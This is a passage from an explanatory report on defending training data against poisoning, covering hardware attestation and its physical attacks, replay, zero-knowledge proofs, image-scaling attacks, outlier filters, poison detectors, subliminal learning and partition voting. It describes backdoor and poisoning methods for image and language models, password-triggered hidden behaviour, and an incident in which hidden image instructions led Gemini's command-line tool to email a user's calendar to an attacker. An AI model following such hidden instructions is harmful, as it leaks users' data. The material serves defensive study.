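### How Atlas produces and checks records

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a framework from Intel's research laboratories that backs such records with trusted hardware. The framework covers a model's life cycle from data preparation to deployment. Suppose the department hires a computing firm to resize its photographs and wants evidence that the firm ran version 3.1 of the script.

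The firm installs an attestation client alongside the resizing job. The client first measures the artifacts, which means it hashes every file that goes into the job. The job runs in a trusted execution environment. The prototype uses Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine from whoever controls the physical machine. Before the job starts, the client checks that the environment's hardware and software are the expected ones. It then tracks what the job does to the data.

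When the job finishes, the client hashes the small photographs and records these hashes with the input hashes and details of the software. It signs the record with a key generated inside the trusted execution environment, so the firm's administrators shouldn't be able to sign a false one.

The client then links the records into a chain. If a filtering program selected the photographs before the firm resized them, the resizing record contains the hash of the filtering record, and the training record will contain the hash of the resizing record. Nobody can rewrite an old record without breaking the link to the next one.

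All the records go into a log that allows additions but exposes any change to earlier entries. The log also holds what Spoczynski and colleagues call golden values, the known-good hashes of approved data and software. Using this log makes it hard for the firm to show the department one history and the neighbouring county another.

The verification service runs whenever a new job takes in data. When the training job receives the small photographs, the service first checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the hashes match the golden values. It then uses the hardware's reports to confirm that the resizing job ran as expected. Finally, it follows the chain of records back as far as the department's policy requires. If that policy stops at the resizing job, the service will not detect a missing or faulty record from an earlier step.

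Spoczynski and colleagues tested the Atlas prototype on two fine-tuning jobs, one for the language model BERT and one for a model that ranks search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mainly from generating manifests. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half. The researchers call these tests preliminary and plan more extensive ones.

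Both case studies were training jobs, so the 8% may not apply to preprocessing. Training involves a lot of calculation for each file it reads, whereas resizing a photograph takes perhaps a few hundredths of a second, so hashing and recording could add a larger percentage to the processing time.

Atlas also relies on the verifiers, the model's users and whoever runs the log to be trustworthy. Its security depends on the hardware having no known vulnerabilities and on the participating organisations protecting their keys. It does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from traces such as the timing of a calculation. Spoczynski and colleagues describe attestation for GPUs as a gap. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but it would need newer hardware to cover work on the GPU as fully. This matters for preprocessing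 because some pipelines resize images on the GPU.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published TEE.fail, an attack of a kind that Atlas excludes. Someone with physical access to a server can place a device between its processor and memory and observe the encrypted traffic. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

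The team extracted Intel processors' attestation keys from machines that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could use such a key to sign reports for software that had never run in a trusted execution environment. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for GPU work by presenting a report from a different computer, while the work ran without protection. A related attack on AMD's equivalent technology recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

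In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because, they report, Intel says no update can change the memory encryption in current processors.

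The vendors' position is defensible for a large cloud data centre, where guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the servers. But it means that anyone relying on attestation must still trust whoever physically controls the machine. If the department's contractor keeps a server in its own office, it could forge a report that ties a signed lorry photograph to a poisoned small one, and Atlas would accept it. A contractor that rents a machine from a cloud company would need an accomplice inside the data centre to do the same.

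The department should therefore decide which machines it trusts, rather than accept a report from any up-to-date processor. In a note on two earlier physical attacks, Intel (2025) advises those who rely on attestation to understand how well a platform is physically protected, and says that owners can use certificates to show which platforms they control. Chuang and colleagues say that some users of trusted hardware have begun to adopt two similar measures, checking that the machine is in a secure cloud facility and accepting reports only from listed processors.

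Attacks that need no physical access also continue to appear. In April 2026, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responded to research in which a malicious cloud host inferred sensitive data from TDX virtual machines by observing cache behaviour and timing. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance. Such an attack compromises privacy by letting the host learn about the photographs, but it doesn't in itself let the host change them.

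### Running the script again

The department can check the files by repeating the job instead of relying on special hardware, so a forged attestation would not affect the result. It keeps the signed originals, runs version 3.1 on them using a machine it controls, and compares the hashes of the new small files with those in the record.

Repeating a resizing job takes little computation. At 20 milliseconds per photograph, one processor core would resize two million in about eleven hours, and sixteen cores would take less than one hour. Every file is worth checking because poisoned samples can be so sparse. If the contractor altered 300 of the two million photographs, repeating the job on a random 10,000 would have a 78% chance of catching at least one, compared with only 14% for a random 1,000.

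However, honest reruns don't always produce identical files. Bilinear resizing, for example, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones, but software libraries differ in which ones they use. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) examined the source code of three popular libraries. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the bilinear method used a window two pixels wide however much it shrank the picture. Pillow widened the window in proportion to the reduction, so its window would be six pixels wide at the department's threefold reduction. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) adds that libraries differ in how they align the old and new pixels, and in their bugs.

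Using exactly the same library version removes most of these differences, but some can remain. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A parallel program may add them in a different order each time, and two processor models may use different instructions for the same calculation. If one run gives a pixel a brightness of 127.4999 and another gives 127.5001, the first rounds to 127 and the second to 128. This invisible difference gives the two files completely different hashes.

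A checker could accept small files whose pixels differ by no more than one brightness level. An attacker could then spread a faint pattern over all 691,200 brightness values in a 640 by 360 colour picture, though it is unclear whether a model would learn a trigger that faint. The department could instead force the script to use whole-number arithmetic or a single thread, which would make it somewhat slower.

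If the department has to rerun the whole job anyway, it can discard the contractor's small files and train on the ones it produced itself. The neighbouring county could do the same with the signed originals. Replay is therefore a stronger check for resizing than for training, where a full rerun may be too expensive.

### Proving an edit without showing the original

The county can repeat the resizing only if it has the large photographs, and the department may not be allowed to share them. Number plates and drivers' faces might be identifiable at 1920 by 1080 but not at 640 by 360. The department could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a large photograph with a valid camera signature, and that resizing this photograph in the agreed way gives the small one. The county would see only the small photograph and the proof.

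Naveh and Tromer demonstrated the idea in 2016 with a system called PhotoProof, but Datta and colleagues judge that it produced proofs too slowly to be practical. *ZK-IMG* (2022) was about a hundred times as fast and could keep both the original and the edited picture hidden. However, its largest test picture had 0.9 megapixels, less than half as many as the department's photographs.

Proving that the hidden photograph matches the hash the camera signed takes more work than proving the edit. SHA-256 scrambles its input with many operations that take a lot of computation to express in a zero-knowledge proof, and a 30-megapixel photograph is about 90 megabytes of input. Datta and colleagues have the camera use a different hash, which multiplies the list of pixel values by a fixed matrix of random-looking numbers to give a 4-kilobyte result, then shortens that to 32 bytes. Matrix multiplication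 takes little computation to prove. But finding two inputs with the same result is hard only if the inputs are small numbers, so the proof must also show that every pixel value is between 0 and 255.

VerITAS was, as far as Datta and colleagues know, the first system to prove edits to signed 30-megapixel photographs. It can prove bilinear resizing as well as crops, blurs and conversion to greyscale. For a photograph from a camera, making the proof took under an hour and cost about $2.42 in rented computing. A more powerful signer, such as an AI company's server, can cut this to under five minutes and $0.09 by doing extra work when it signs. Checking either proof takes about two seconds in a web browser.

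*HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) reduced the time and memory needed. On a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory, it proved a crop of a 33-megapixel photograph in 6.6 minutes using 27 gigabytes. VerITAS ran out of memory on the same laptop above 4 megapixels. Two other recent systems, VIMz and TilesProof-MT, needed far less memory for the same crop (9.4 and 3.1 gigabytes) but took about 16 and 4.5 times as long. Greiner and colleagues also found a privacy flaw in VerITAS. When it proves a conversion to greyscale, it reveals each pixel's rounding error, and someone could use these errors to reconstruct much of the original colour picture.

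These proofs are reasonable for one newspaper photograph but expensive or slow for a training set. If the cost of a VerITAS proof were proportional to the number of pixels, each of the department's 2-megapixel photographs would cost about 17 cents, and two million would cost more than $330,000. On the same assumption, HyperVerITAS would take about 25 seconds per photograph, or more than a year and a half for the whole collection on one laptop. Its prototype handles only crops and greyscale so far, although Greiner and colleagues say other edits would be easy to add. The department's cameras would also need new software, since neither system works efficiently with an ordinary SHA-256 signature.

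Cropping can be verified with much less computation. A camera can hash a picture in blocks and sign the list of hashes. Someone who crops the picture removes some blocks but passes on their hashes, so the signature is still valid for the blocks that remain. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) presents croppable signatures for JPEG files and describes zero-knowledge systems as more flexible but much less efficient. Croppable signatures can't handle resizing, because it creates new pixels that the camera never hashed.

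### Poison that appears only after resizing

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) says that trusted computing can guarantee a program does what it is told, provided that it was constructed correctly. The same condition applies to replay and zero-knowledge proofs. An approved resizing script can turn a harmless-looking photograph into a poisoned one, and all three methods will still confirm that the script ran as written.

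Nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest method, keeps some pixels and ignores the rest. To reduce a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256, it keeps one pixel from each four-by-four block, or one in 16. An attacker can replace just those pixels with a second picture. A person who looks at the full-size version sees the original picture with some faint speckling, while the model receives only the second picture.

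This trick, known as an image-scaling attack, also works against some methods that blend pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues give a limit on the share of pixels that a method reads:

share ≤ (σ<sub>h</sub> × σ<sub>v</sub>) / (β<sub>h</sub> × β<sub>v</sub>)

Here β is the factor by which the picture shrinks, σ is the width of the window of original pixels that the method uses for each new one, and h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. With a factor of 4 and a window of 1 in both directions, the limit is 1/16. The smaller the share, the easier it is to hide a picture. The attack software looks for the smallest overall change to the visible picture that makes its resized version match the hidden one.

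The department's threefold reduction is fairly mild, since nearest-neighbour resizing would read one pixel in nine. But an outside supplier can choose a larger factor. If the vendor of the snow scenes delivered them at 6,400 by 3,600 pixels, the method would read only one pixel in a hundred. Quiring, Klein and colleagues asked 36 people what they saw in attack images. With the OpenCV and TensorFlow methods they tested, most participants missed the hidden picture once the factor was above 5.

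A vendor could supply a snow scene that shows a car at full size and a lorry with a green triangle on its door after resizing. An honest worker sees the full-size picture and correctly labels it "car". The vendor's signature, the worker's signature, the attestation and the resizing record are all valid, but the training program receives a picture of a lorry with a green triangle and the label "car". The attacker has obtained the same false label as the bribed labeller, without bribing anyone. The vendor would need to know the resizing method and the final size. An insider could reveal both, and Trail of Bits identified the resizing methods of several commercial AI systems by sending them test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

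Quiring and Rieck (2020) showed in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* that hiding poison in this way hardly weakens it. They enlarged the small CIFAR-10 images to 256 by 256 pixels so that the training program would have to shrink them to 32 by 32. In one experiment, they added a black square to a corner of 5% of the training images as the trigger and changed the labels. The backdoor worked almost every time, and it worked equally well when the square appeared only after resizing. The hidden square left some visible noise in the full-size images, but they thought a quick inspection would probably miss it.

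In a second experiment, Quiring and Rieck did not change the labels. To make a model mistake a particular dog for a cat, for example, they blended a faint copy of the dog into many pictures of cats. A person can normally see the dog in such pictures, but the image-scaling attack made it invisible at full size, even on close inspection. The poisoning was only slightly less successful as a result.

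They also tested two detectors that shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. Neither could reliably find the hidden squares, which were too small to make much difference to the whole picture. The better detector caught 94.5% of the blended images while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. It caught considerably fewer when the attackers matched the brightness levels of the hidden and visible pictures.

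A better defence is to prevent the attack by choosing a resizing method that uses every pixel. Area averaging, which many libraries offer, sets each new pixel to the average of the block it replaces. Suppose every pixel in a four-by-four block has a brightness of 200, and an attacker darkens to 20 the one pixel that nearest-neighbour resizing would keep. Nearest-neighbour resizing returns 20, while area averaging returns (15 × 200 + 20) / 16, or about 189. To bring the average down to 20, the attacker would have to darken the whole block, which anyone looking at the full-size picture would notice.

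Area averaging weakens the hidden picture but doesn't remove it. In the example, the new pixel is still 11 levels darker than it should be. Quiring, Klein and colleagues found that such traces were too weak to make a model recognise the hidden picture, though they sometimes caused other errors. They also propose a filter that replaces each pixel the resizing method would read with the median of the neighbouring pixels it wouldn't read. An attacker would have to change about half of those neighbours to control the median.

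*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, however, found that most such defences fail when the attacker exploits weaknesses in both the model and the resizing at once. Its attack fools a trained model rather than poisoning a training set, but it suggests that a faint trace could be enough for a trigger. Area averaging still seems a sensible default, since it takes little compute and makes scaling attacks much harder to hide.

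Recent work shows that the weakness persists, although it concerns finished models. In August 2025, Trail of Bits hid instructions in pictures that looked harmless at full size. When a user gave one to Google's Gemini command-line tool, which shrank it, the model followed the instructions and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool was set up to do this without asking for confirmation. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) adjusted its attack images according to the target model's responses and succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for images prepared in advance. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful if a model misses the hidden content in a 512 by 512 picture but finds it in a 64 by 64 version. That test doesn't establish whether a person would notice anything.

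Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of downscaling them. If a system has to shrink pictures, it should show the user the version the model will receive. The department can apply the same advice to training by resizing the photographs first and giving labellers the small versions. In the snow scene, the worker would then see the lorry and type "lorry". Any program that searches for poison should also examine the small versions, because the model learns from them.

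## Filtering out injected samples that carry valid signatures

Suppose 300 of the vendor's 40,000 snow scenes show lorries with a green triangle on the door and are labelled "car". Like the bribed labeller's samples, these scenes pass every check of signatures, hashes and processing records. To find them, somebody has to examine the pictures and labels, or their effect on a model.

Nobody can look closely at two million photographs, so the department needs a program to do most of the checking. Many such programs search for outliers, meaning samples that differ from the others with the same label. The reasoning is that a poisoned sample must be unusual in some way, or it would teach the model nothing new.

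### Scoring samples by their main direction of variation

Before a neural network settles on a label for a picture, it turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for outliers among these features rather than among the pixels. A network trained on poisoned data learns that the trigger is a strong sign of the false label, so the trigger changes the features a great deal. Their method has six steps:

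1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all n samples with one label, such as "car", and record the features r<sub>i</sub> of each sample from one of the network's last layers.
3. Centre the features by subtracting their average, r̄, from each r<sub>i</sub>.
4. Find the main direction of variation, v, along which the centred features are most spread out. (In mathematical terms, v is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred features.)
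5. Give each sample the score ((r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) · v)<sup>2</sup>, the square of its distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other label, and train a new network on what is left.

The defender has to guess the largest number of samples an attacker could have poisoned, and removes one and a half times that number from each class.

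Suppose 950 clean "car" photographs have features with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and 50 poisoned ones lie around a point 12 units from the clean average. The poisoned photographs shift the overall average 0.6 units towards that point. Along the line between the two groups, the variance is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.8, compared with 1 in other directions, so step 4 picks out that line. A typical poisoned photograph is 11.4 units from the overall average along it and scores about 11.4<sup>2</sup>, or 130, while most clean ones score below 7.

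Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

(distance between the group averages)<sup>2</sup> ≥ 6σ<sup>2</sup> / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ<sup>2</sup> is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. When 5% of a class is poisoned, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. If the department has a million photographs labelled "car" and 300 of them are poisoned, the required distance rises to about 141. The method can work at shorter distances than the proof requires, but ordinary differences, such as those between day and night, would probably hide so small a group. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker may need only a few hundred samples however large the dataset is.

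Provenance records can help here because they let the department run the method separately on the "car" photographs that one worker labelled. If that worker labelled 5,000 of them, including the 300 poisoned ones, the poisoned share is 6% and the required distance falls to 10.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs and left 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was at most one percentage point higher than on a network trained on clean data. The same method did not work when applied directly to the pixels. The method also discards clean data. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 are clean.

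All these poisoned images had false labels and a visible mark. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images that had neither. The researchers assumed the defender knew which class contained the poison, and they let the method flag 135 images to find the 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes the method found none, and at best it found almost half. The features of the poisoned and clean images overlapped too much for any direction to separate them.

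### Guarantees for outlier removal, and attacks that evade it

A filter that catches known attacks may miss new ones, so Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to calculate the most damage any attack could do. Their defender finds the centre of each of two classes and removes samples too far from the centre of their own class, measured either directly or along the line between the two centres. It then uses the remaining samples to train a linear classifier, a simple model that draws a flat boundary between the classes.

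Any poison that survives must lie inside the region the filter allows. If the attacker adds a fraction ε of poisoned samples, then for any model θ the worst possible training loss (a measure of error) is at most

(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (loss of θ on the worst sample the filter allows)

Finding the θ that minimizes this sum gives an approximate upper bound on the damage. The bound assumes that there is enough data for the training loss to predict the loss on new data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean samples that matter much. It also requires a type of loss function that neural networks don't have.

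*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) then attacked five filters of this kind. They included the two distance rules, a rule that removes samples the model fits badly, and one that removes samples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Each filter removed 5% of every class.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Error when the filter knows the true class centres (2017) | Error with 3% poison and filters fitted to the poisoned data (2018) |
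|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 0.7% | at most 4% with 30% poison; calculated ceiling 7% | almost unchanged |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1.3% | at most 4% with 30% poison; calculated ceiling 10% | 8% |
| Enron (spam and ordinary email) | 3% | – | 24% |
| IMDB (good and bad film reviews) | 12% | 23% with 3% poison | 29% |

The nearest-neighbour rule was easy to beat. If an attacker puts six almost identical samples together, each has five close neighbours and looks normal, however far the cluster is from the other data. The distance rules are harder to fool, because poisoning 3% of the data can't move the centre of a class very far. To get past them, Koh and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the most harmful positions just inside the region the rules permit. They also prove that, for linear classifiers, an attacker who repeats only two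 distinct samples, one per class, can do as much damage as one who uses many different ones. Deleting exact duplicates helps little, because the attacker can add a bit of random noise to make the copies differ.

The same three people wrote both papers, and the second doesn't refute the first. In both, some datasets are much easier to defend than others. The digits form two well-separated groups, so the filter leaves an attacker little room to do harm. The film reviews have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most are irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative. An attacker can use these irrelevant features to do harm with samples that stay fairly close to the centre.

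The papers also agree that a filter's protection depends on the data the defender uses to set it up. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave their filter the true class centres, which no real defender knows. When they calculated the centres from data with 30% added poison, the error on the digits reached 40%, because the poison had moved the centres and therefore the filter's boundaries. With 5% poison or less, the digits and the Dogfish photographs were still safe. The department would do better to fit its filter to a small set of photographs it has checked by hand.

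Koh and colleagues gave their attacker many advantages, including access to the clean training data and the test set. Their attacks also aimed to raise the overall error rate rather than create a backdoor. Even so, their results are a good reason to distrust a filter that researchers have tested only against attackers who didn't try to evade it.

### Poisoned text in ordinary curation

Developers of language models already filter their data heavily. They typically remove pages that are very short, full of symbols or repetition, in the wrong language, nearly identical to other pages, or scored badly by a quality classifier. These filters are meant to improve the data, but they might also remove poisoned samples.

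*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measured how many poisoned pages pass the data filters for Olmo 3, an open language model, by replacing real comments on saved web pages with poisoned ones. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through, the language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained. In total, 5.5% of the poisoned pages survived, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Deduplication made no difference. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would therefore need to put about 4,500 through the filters.

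Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting destroyed poison that relied on odd strings, such as a trigger followed by gibberish. But about two-thirds of the false claims in the poisoned comments survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

Poisoned code passes curation filters even more often. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that gather AI training data. Three people checked a sample and found faults such as broken logic or misused functions in 66.5% of the code files. Yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters built for StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. The researchers conclude that curation checks a document's format, not its correctness. In another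 test, 16.4% of the nonsense pages from programs designed to trap web crawlers survived curation. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%.

Zhang and colleagues had six language models look for the faults, using the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92.

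### Detectors built to find poison

Dedicated detectors have a mixed record. One common type measures perplexity and flags text that is hard to predict. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this type on three poisoned sets of fine-tuning data, with a threshold that wrongly flagged up to 5% of clean samples. The detector caught 2.8% of the poison in one set and none in the other two, so flagging samples at random would have worked better. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. Among tweets, for example, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned samples and 233 for clean ones. A filter that flagged unusually predictable text would have done well here, but an attacker who knew about it could write less predictable poison.

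*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried to find the poison using several outlier detectors and a language model as judge. Most set-ups found none of it, and even the best missed more than half. The poisoned examples were well-written and on topic, and contained nothing harmful in themselves.

Results are better for captioned images. The filter *TraceGuard* (2026) found at least 90% of the poisoned samples in each of 19 test datasets, while three rival filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. This is encouraging, but the history of outlier removal is a reason to wait for tests against attackers who have studied the filter.

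Most of these tests use data that researchers have poisoned, but a real defender doesn't know whether any samples are poisoned. *GradSentry* (2026) therefore also tests its filter on clean data. It warns that methods that sort samples into clusters may label one cluster abnormal even when the data is clean. The spectral method has a similar problem because it removes a fixed number of samples from every class, whether or not any are poisoned.

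An insider could also attack the filter itself, by replacing it with a weaker version or poisoning the data used to build it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples in the data from time to time. If these get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. They also advise developers to keep the details of their filters secret, because attackers can otherwise test their poison in advance. Developers of open models can't easily keep these details secret if they want others to check their work.

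### 250 poisoned documents in 100 million

Suppose a developer has a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. Both figures would be very good compared with those of the detectors above. The dataset has 100 million documents, and 250 of them are poisoned.

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 250 | 99,999,750 |
| Flagged | 225 | about 100,000 |
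| Kept | 25 | about 99,900,000 |

About one flagged document in 445 is poisoned. At a minute per document, one person would need about 42 working weeks to review them all, and might not recognise the poisoned ones. Most developers would instead delete everything the filter flags.

For web text, that is a small loss. The curation described in *Olmo 3* (2025) removed about 85% of 252.6 billion documents, so removing another 0.1% would hardly matter. Banerjee and Aarne worry that false alarms will make models less capable. That seems more likely at the 5% rate used in the perplexity test, where the developer would lose five million documents. A low rate can still hurt if the discarded samples are rare ones. The highways department has few snow scenes, and a filter that looks for unusual photographs will tend to remove them.

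The 25 poisoned documents that get past the filter are probably too few for a backdoor like the one that needed 250. But if the attacker submitted 2,500, about 250 would get through, and the poison would still make up only one document in 40,000 before filtering. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that, for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, an attacker would need to poison only 0.00029% of the text even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison.

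A filter like this therefore makes the attack ten times as much work, which may deter someone who has to write or place each document by hand. It does less to stop someone who has automated the job. However, a larger attack also leaves more flagged documents, and if 2,250 of them carry the same supplier's signature, the developer has good reason to check everything else that supplier sent.

### Testing each supplier's samples together

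The department could judge suppliers instead of individual samples. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), which Stokes and colleagues cite, Baracaldo and colleagues used provenance records to group samples by source, then tested each group's effect on the model.

The department could, for example, train one model on all its photographs and another on all except those that worker 22 labelled. If the second model does better on a test set, worker 22's labels are probably harming the model, and the department can set them all aside. With 40 workers and vendors, this would take 41 training runs, whereas testing two million photographs individually would take more than two million. Testing by group can also detect damage that is too slight to measure in one sample.

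Signatures make this approach much stronger, because without them a dishonest worker could file poisoned samples under a colleague's name and get the colleague's work thrown out. But signatures can't stop an attacker who controls many suppliers. Someone who submits 250 poisoned documents from 250 accounts puts only one in each group, so removing any single group will make no visible difference.

The method also needs a test set the department can trust. If worker 22 labelled the test photographs too, a model that has learned the false labels may score better than one that hasn't. The department would have to collect and label the test set separately, and guard it as carefully as its signing keys. It should also compare results class by class, since the damage in Dahme's experiment didn't show in overall accuracy.

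Even then, source-grouped testing works best against poison that makes a model worse at its normal task. It will probably miss a backdoor unless the test set happens to include the trigger.

### Poison with no visible content

In some cases, a sample contains nothing for a person or a content filter to find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The data contained no mention of cats, but the student sometimes picked up the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and making cat puns.

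The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. A preference for cats is harmless, but an attacker might use the same method to pass on a harmful one, and someone who read every line of the training data would see only numbers.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, subliminal learning works only if the teacher and student come from the same base model. This is probably because models with the same starting parameters react to training in similar ways, so a student that imitates the teacher's numbers also moves towards the teacher's other habits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the idea that the signal depends on a model's internal structure and not on the meaning of the data. In its experiments, adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student increased the effect by a factor of 1.9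 in one model family and 1.3 in another.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to the LoRA method of fine-tuning. That explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

Relying on the shared-base condition would be risky in any case. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack, adapted from subliminal learning, that works whichever model produced the data and whichever model learns from it. The attack survived 11 defences that act on the data, including having another model paraphrase every sample. It could also plant behaviour that appears only when the user gives a password. The researchers report that a defender can't filter out the poison even when told exactly how it was inserted. They recommend also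 examining the trained model, including its internal workings.

Injected samples may carry traces that a reader can't see. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also studied teachers whose preferences came from direct changes to their internal activity instead of from a prompt. For data from these teachers, the parent model's gradients, meaning the parameter changes the data would cause, were detectably linked to the hidden preference. This result is far from a working filter, and it covers only one way of making the data.

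Provenance records are more useful here than content inspection. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to record which model generated each synthetic sample, and to be especially careful with data from the model they are training. With these records, a developer can exclude text from models built on the same base model as the new one, and can find all the text from a particular model if that model later turns out to be compromised. The records would not help against poisoned samples from a teacher model that everyone still trusts.

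### Voting by models trained on separate data

Some poisoned samples will get through, so it would help to limit their effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by training many models on separate parts of the dataset and taking a vote over their predictions.

The department could use a hash of each photograph and label to assign the sample to one of 1,000 groups, then train one model on each group. When a new photograph arrives, all 1,000 models classify it and the department uses the most common answer. Each training sample belongs to only one group, so an attacker who adds one sample can change at most one model's vote.

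Suppose 620 models vote "lorry" and 380 vote "car". Every model that switches from "lorry" to "car" narrows the gap by two votes. The gap is 240, so the attacker has to switch 120 models to produce a tie. In general, the number of added samples that cannot change the answer is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. In this example it is 119 or 120, depending on which answer wins a tie.

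This guarantee doesn't depend on the content of the poisoned samples or the attacker's skill. It does require that a sample's group depend only on the sample's own content, and that training on the same group always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi meet the second requirement by sorting the samples and fixing the random seeds. Altering an existing sample counts as removing one and adding another, so the same vote protects against only about 60 altered samples. A variant of the method counts a changed label as one change instead of two.

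*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. If the 620 to 380 vote was on a lorry with a green triangle, 100 poisoned samples can't have decided the answer. But each photograph has its own guarantee, and a vote of 510 to 490 protects against only about ten poisoned samples. To withstand all 300 of the vendor's poisoned pictures, the department would need a vote of about 800 to 200.

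The cost is accuracy, because each model learns from so little data.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Added or removed samples that at least half the test images can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German road signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
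| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none, since accuracy is below 50% |

For comparison, Tran and colleagues trained a network with a different design on all of CIFAR-10, and it was about 93% accurate. With 1,000 models, each was trained on only about 50 images and was right 23% of the time on its own. Adding models increases the largest possible gap in votes, but beyond some point the individual models become so inaccurate that the actual gap shrinks. The method works well on handwritten digits because they are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples.

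Some loss of this kind may be unavoidable. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least n clean samples to learn, the number of poisoned samples a dataset of size N can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. If that is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Later work such as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) can improve the constant but not the N/n scaling.

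The department's 1,000 models would each have 2,000 photographs. If 1% of the photographs show lorries, each model would have 20 photographs of lorries, probably too few to train a reliable detector for a wet night. With 50 models, each would have 400, but even a unanimous vote would protect against only about 25 poisoned samples. The department would also have to run every model on every new photograph. For large language models the method looks impractical, since a model trained on a thousandth of the text would be much weaker, and there is no simple way for models to vote on a paragraph.

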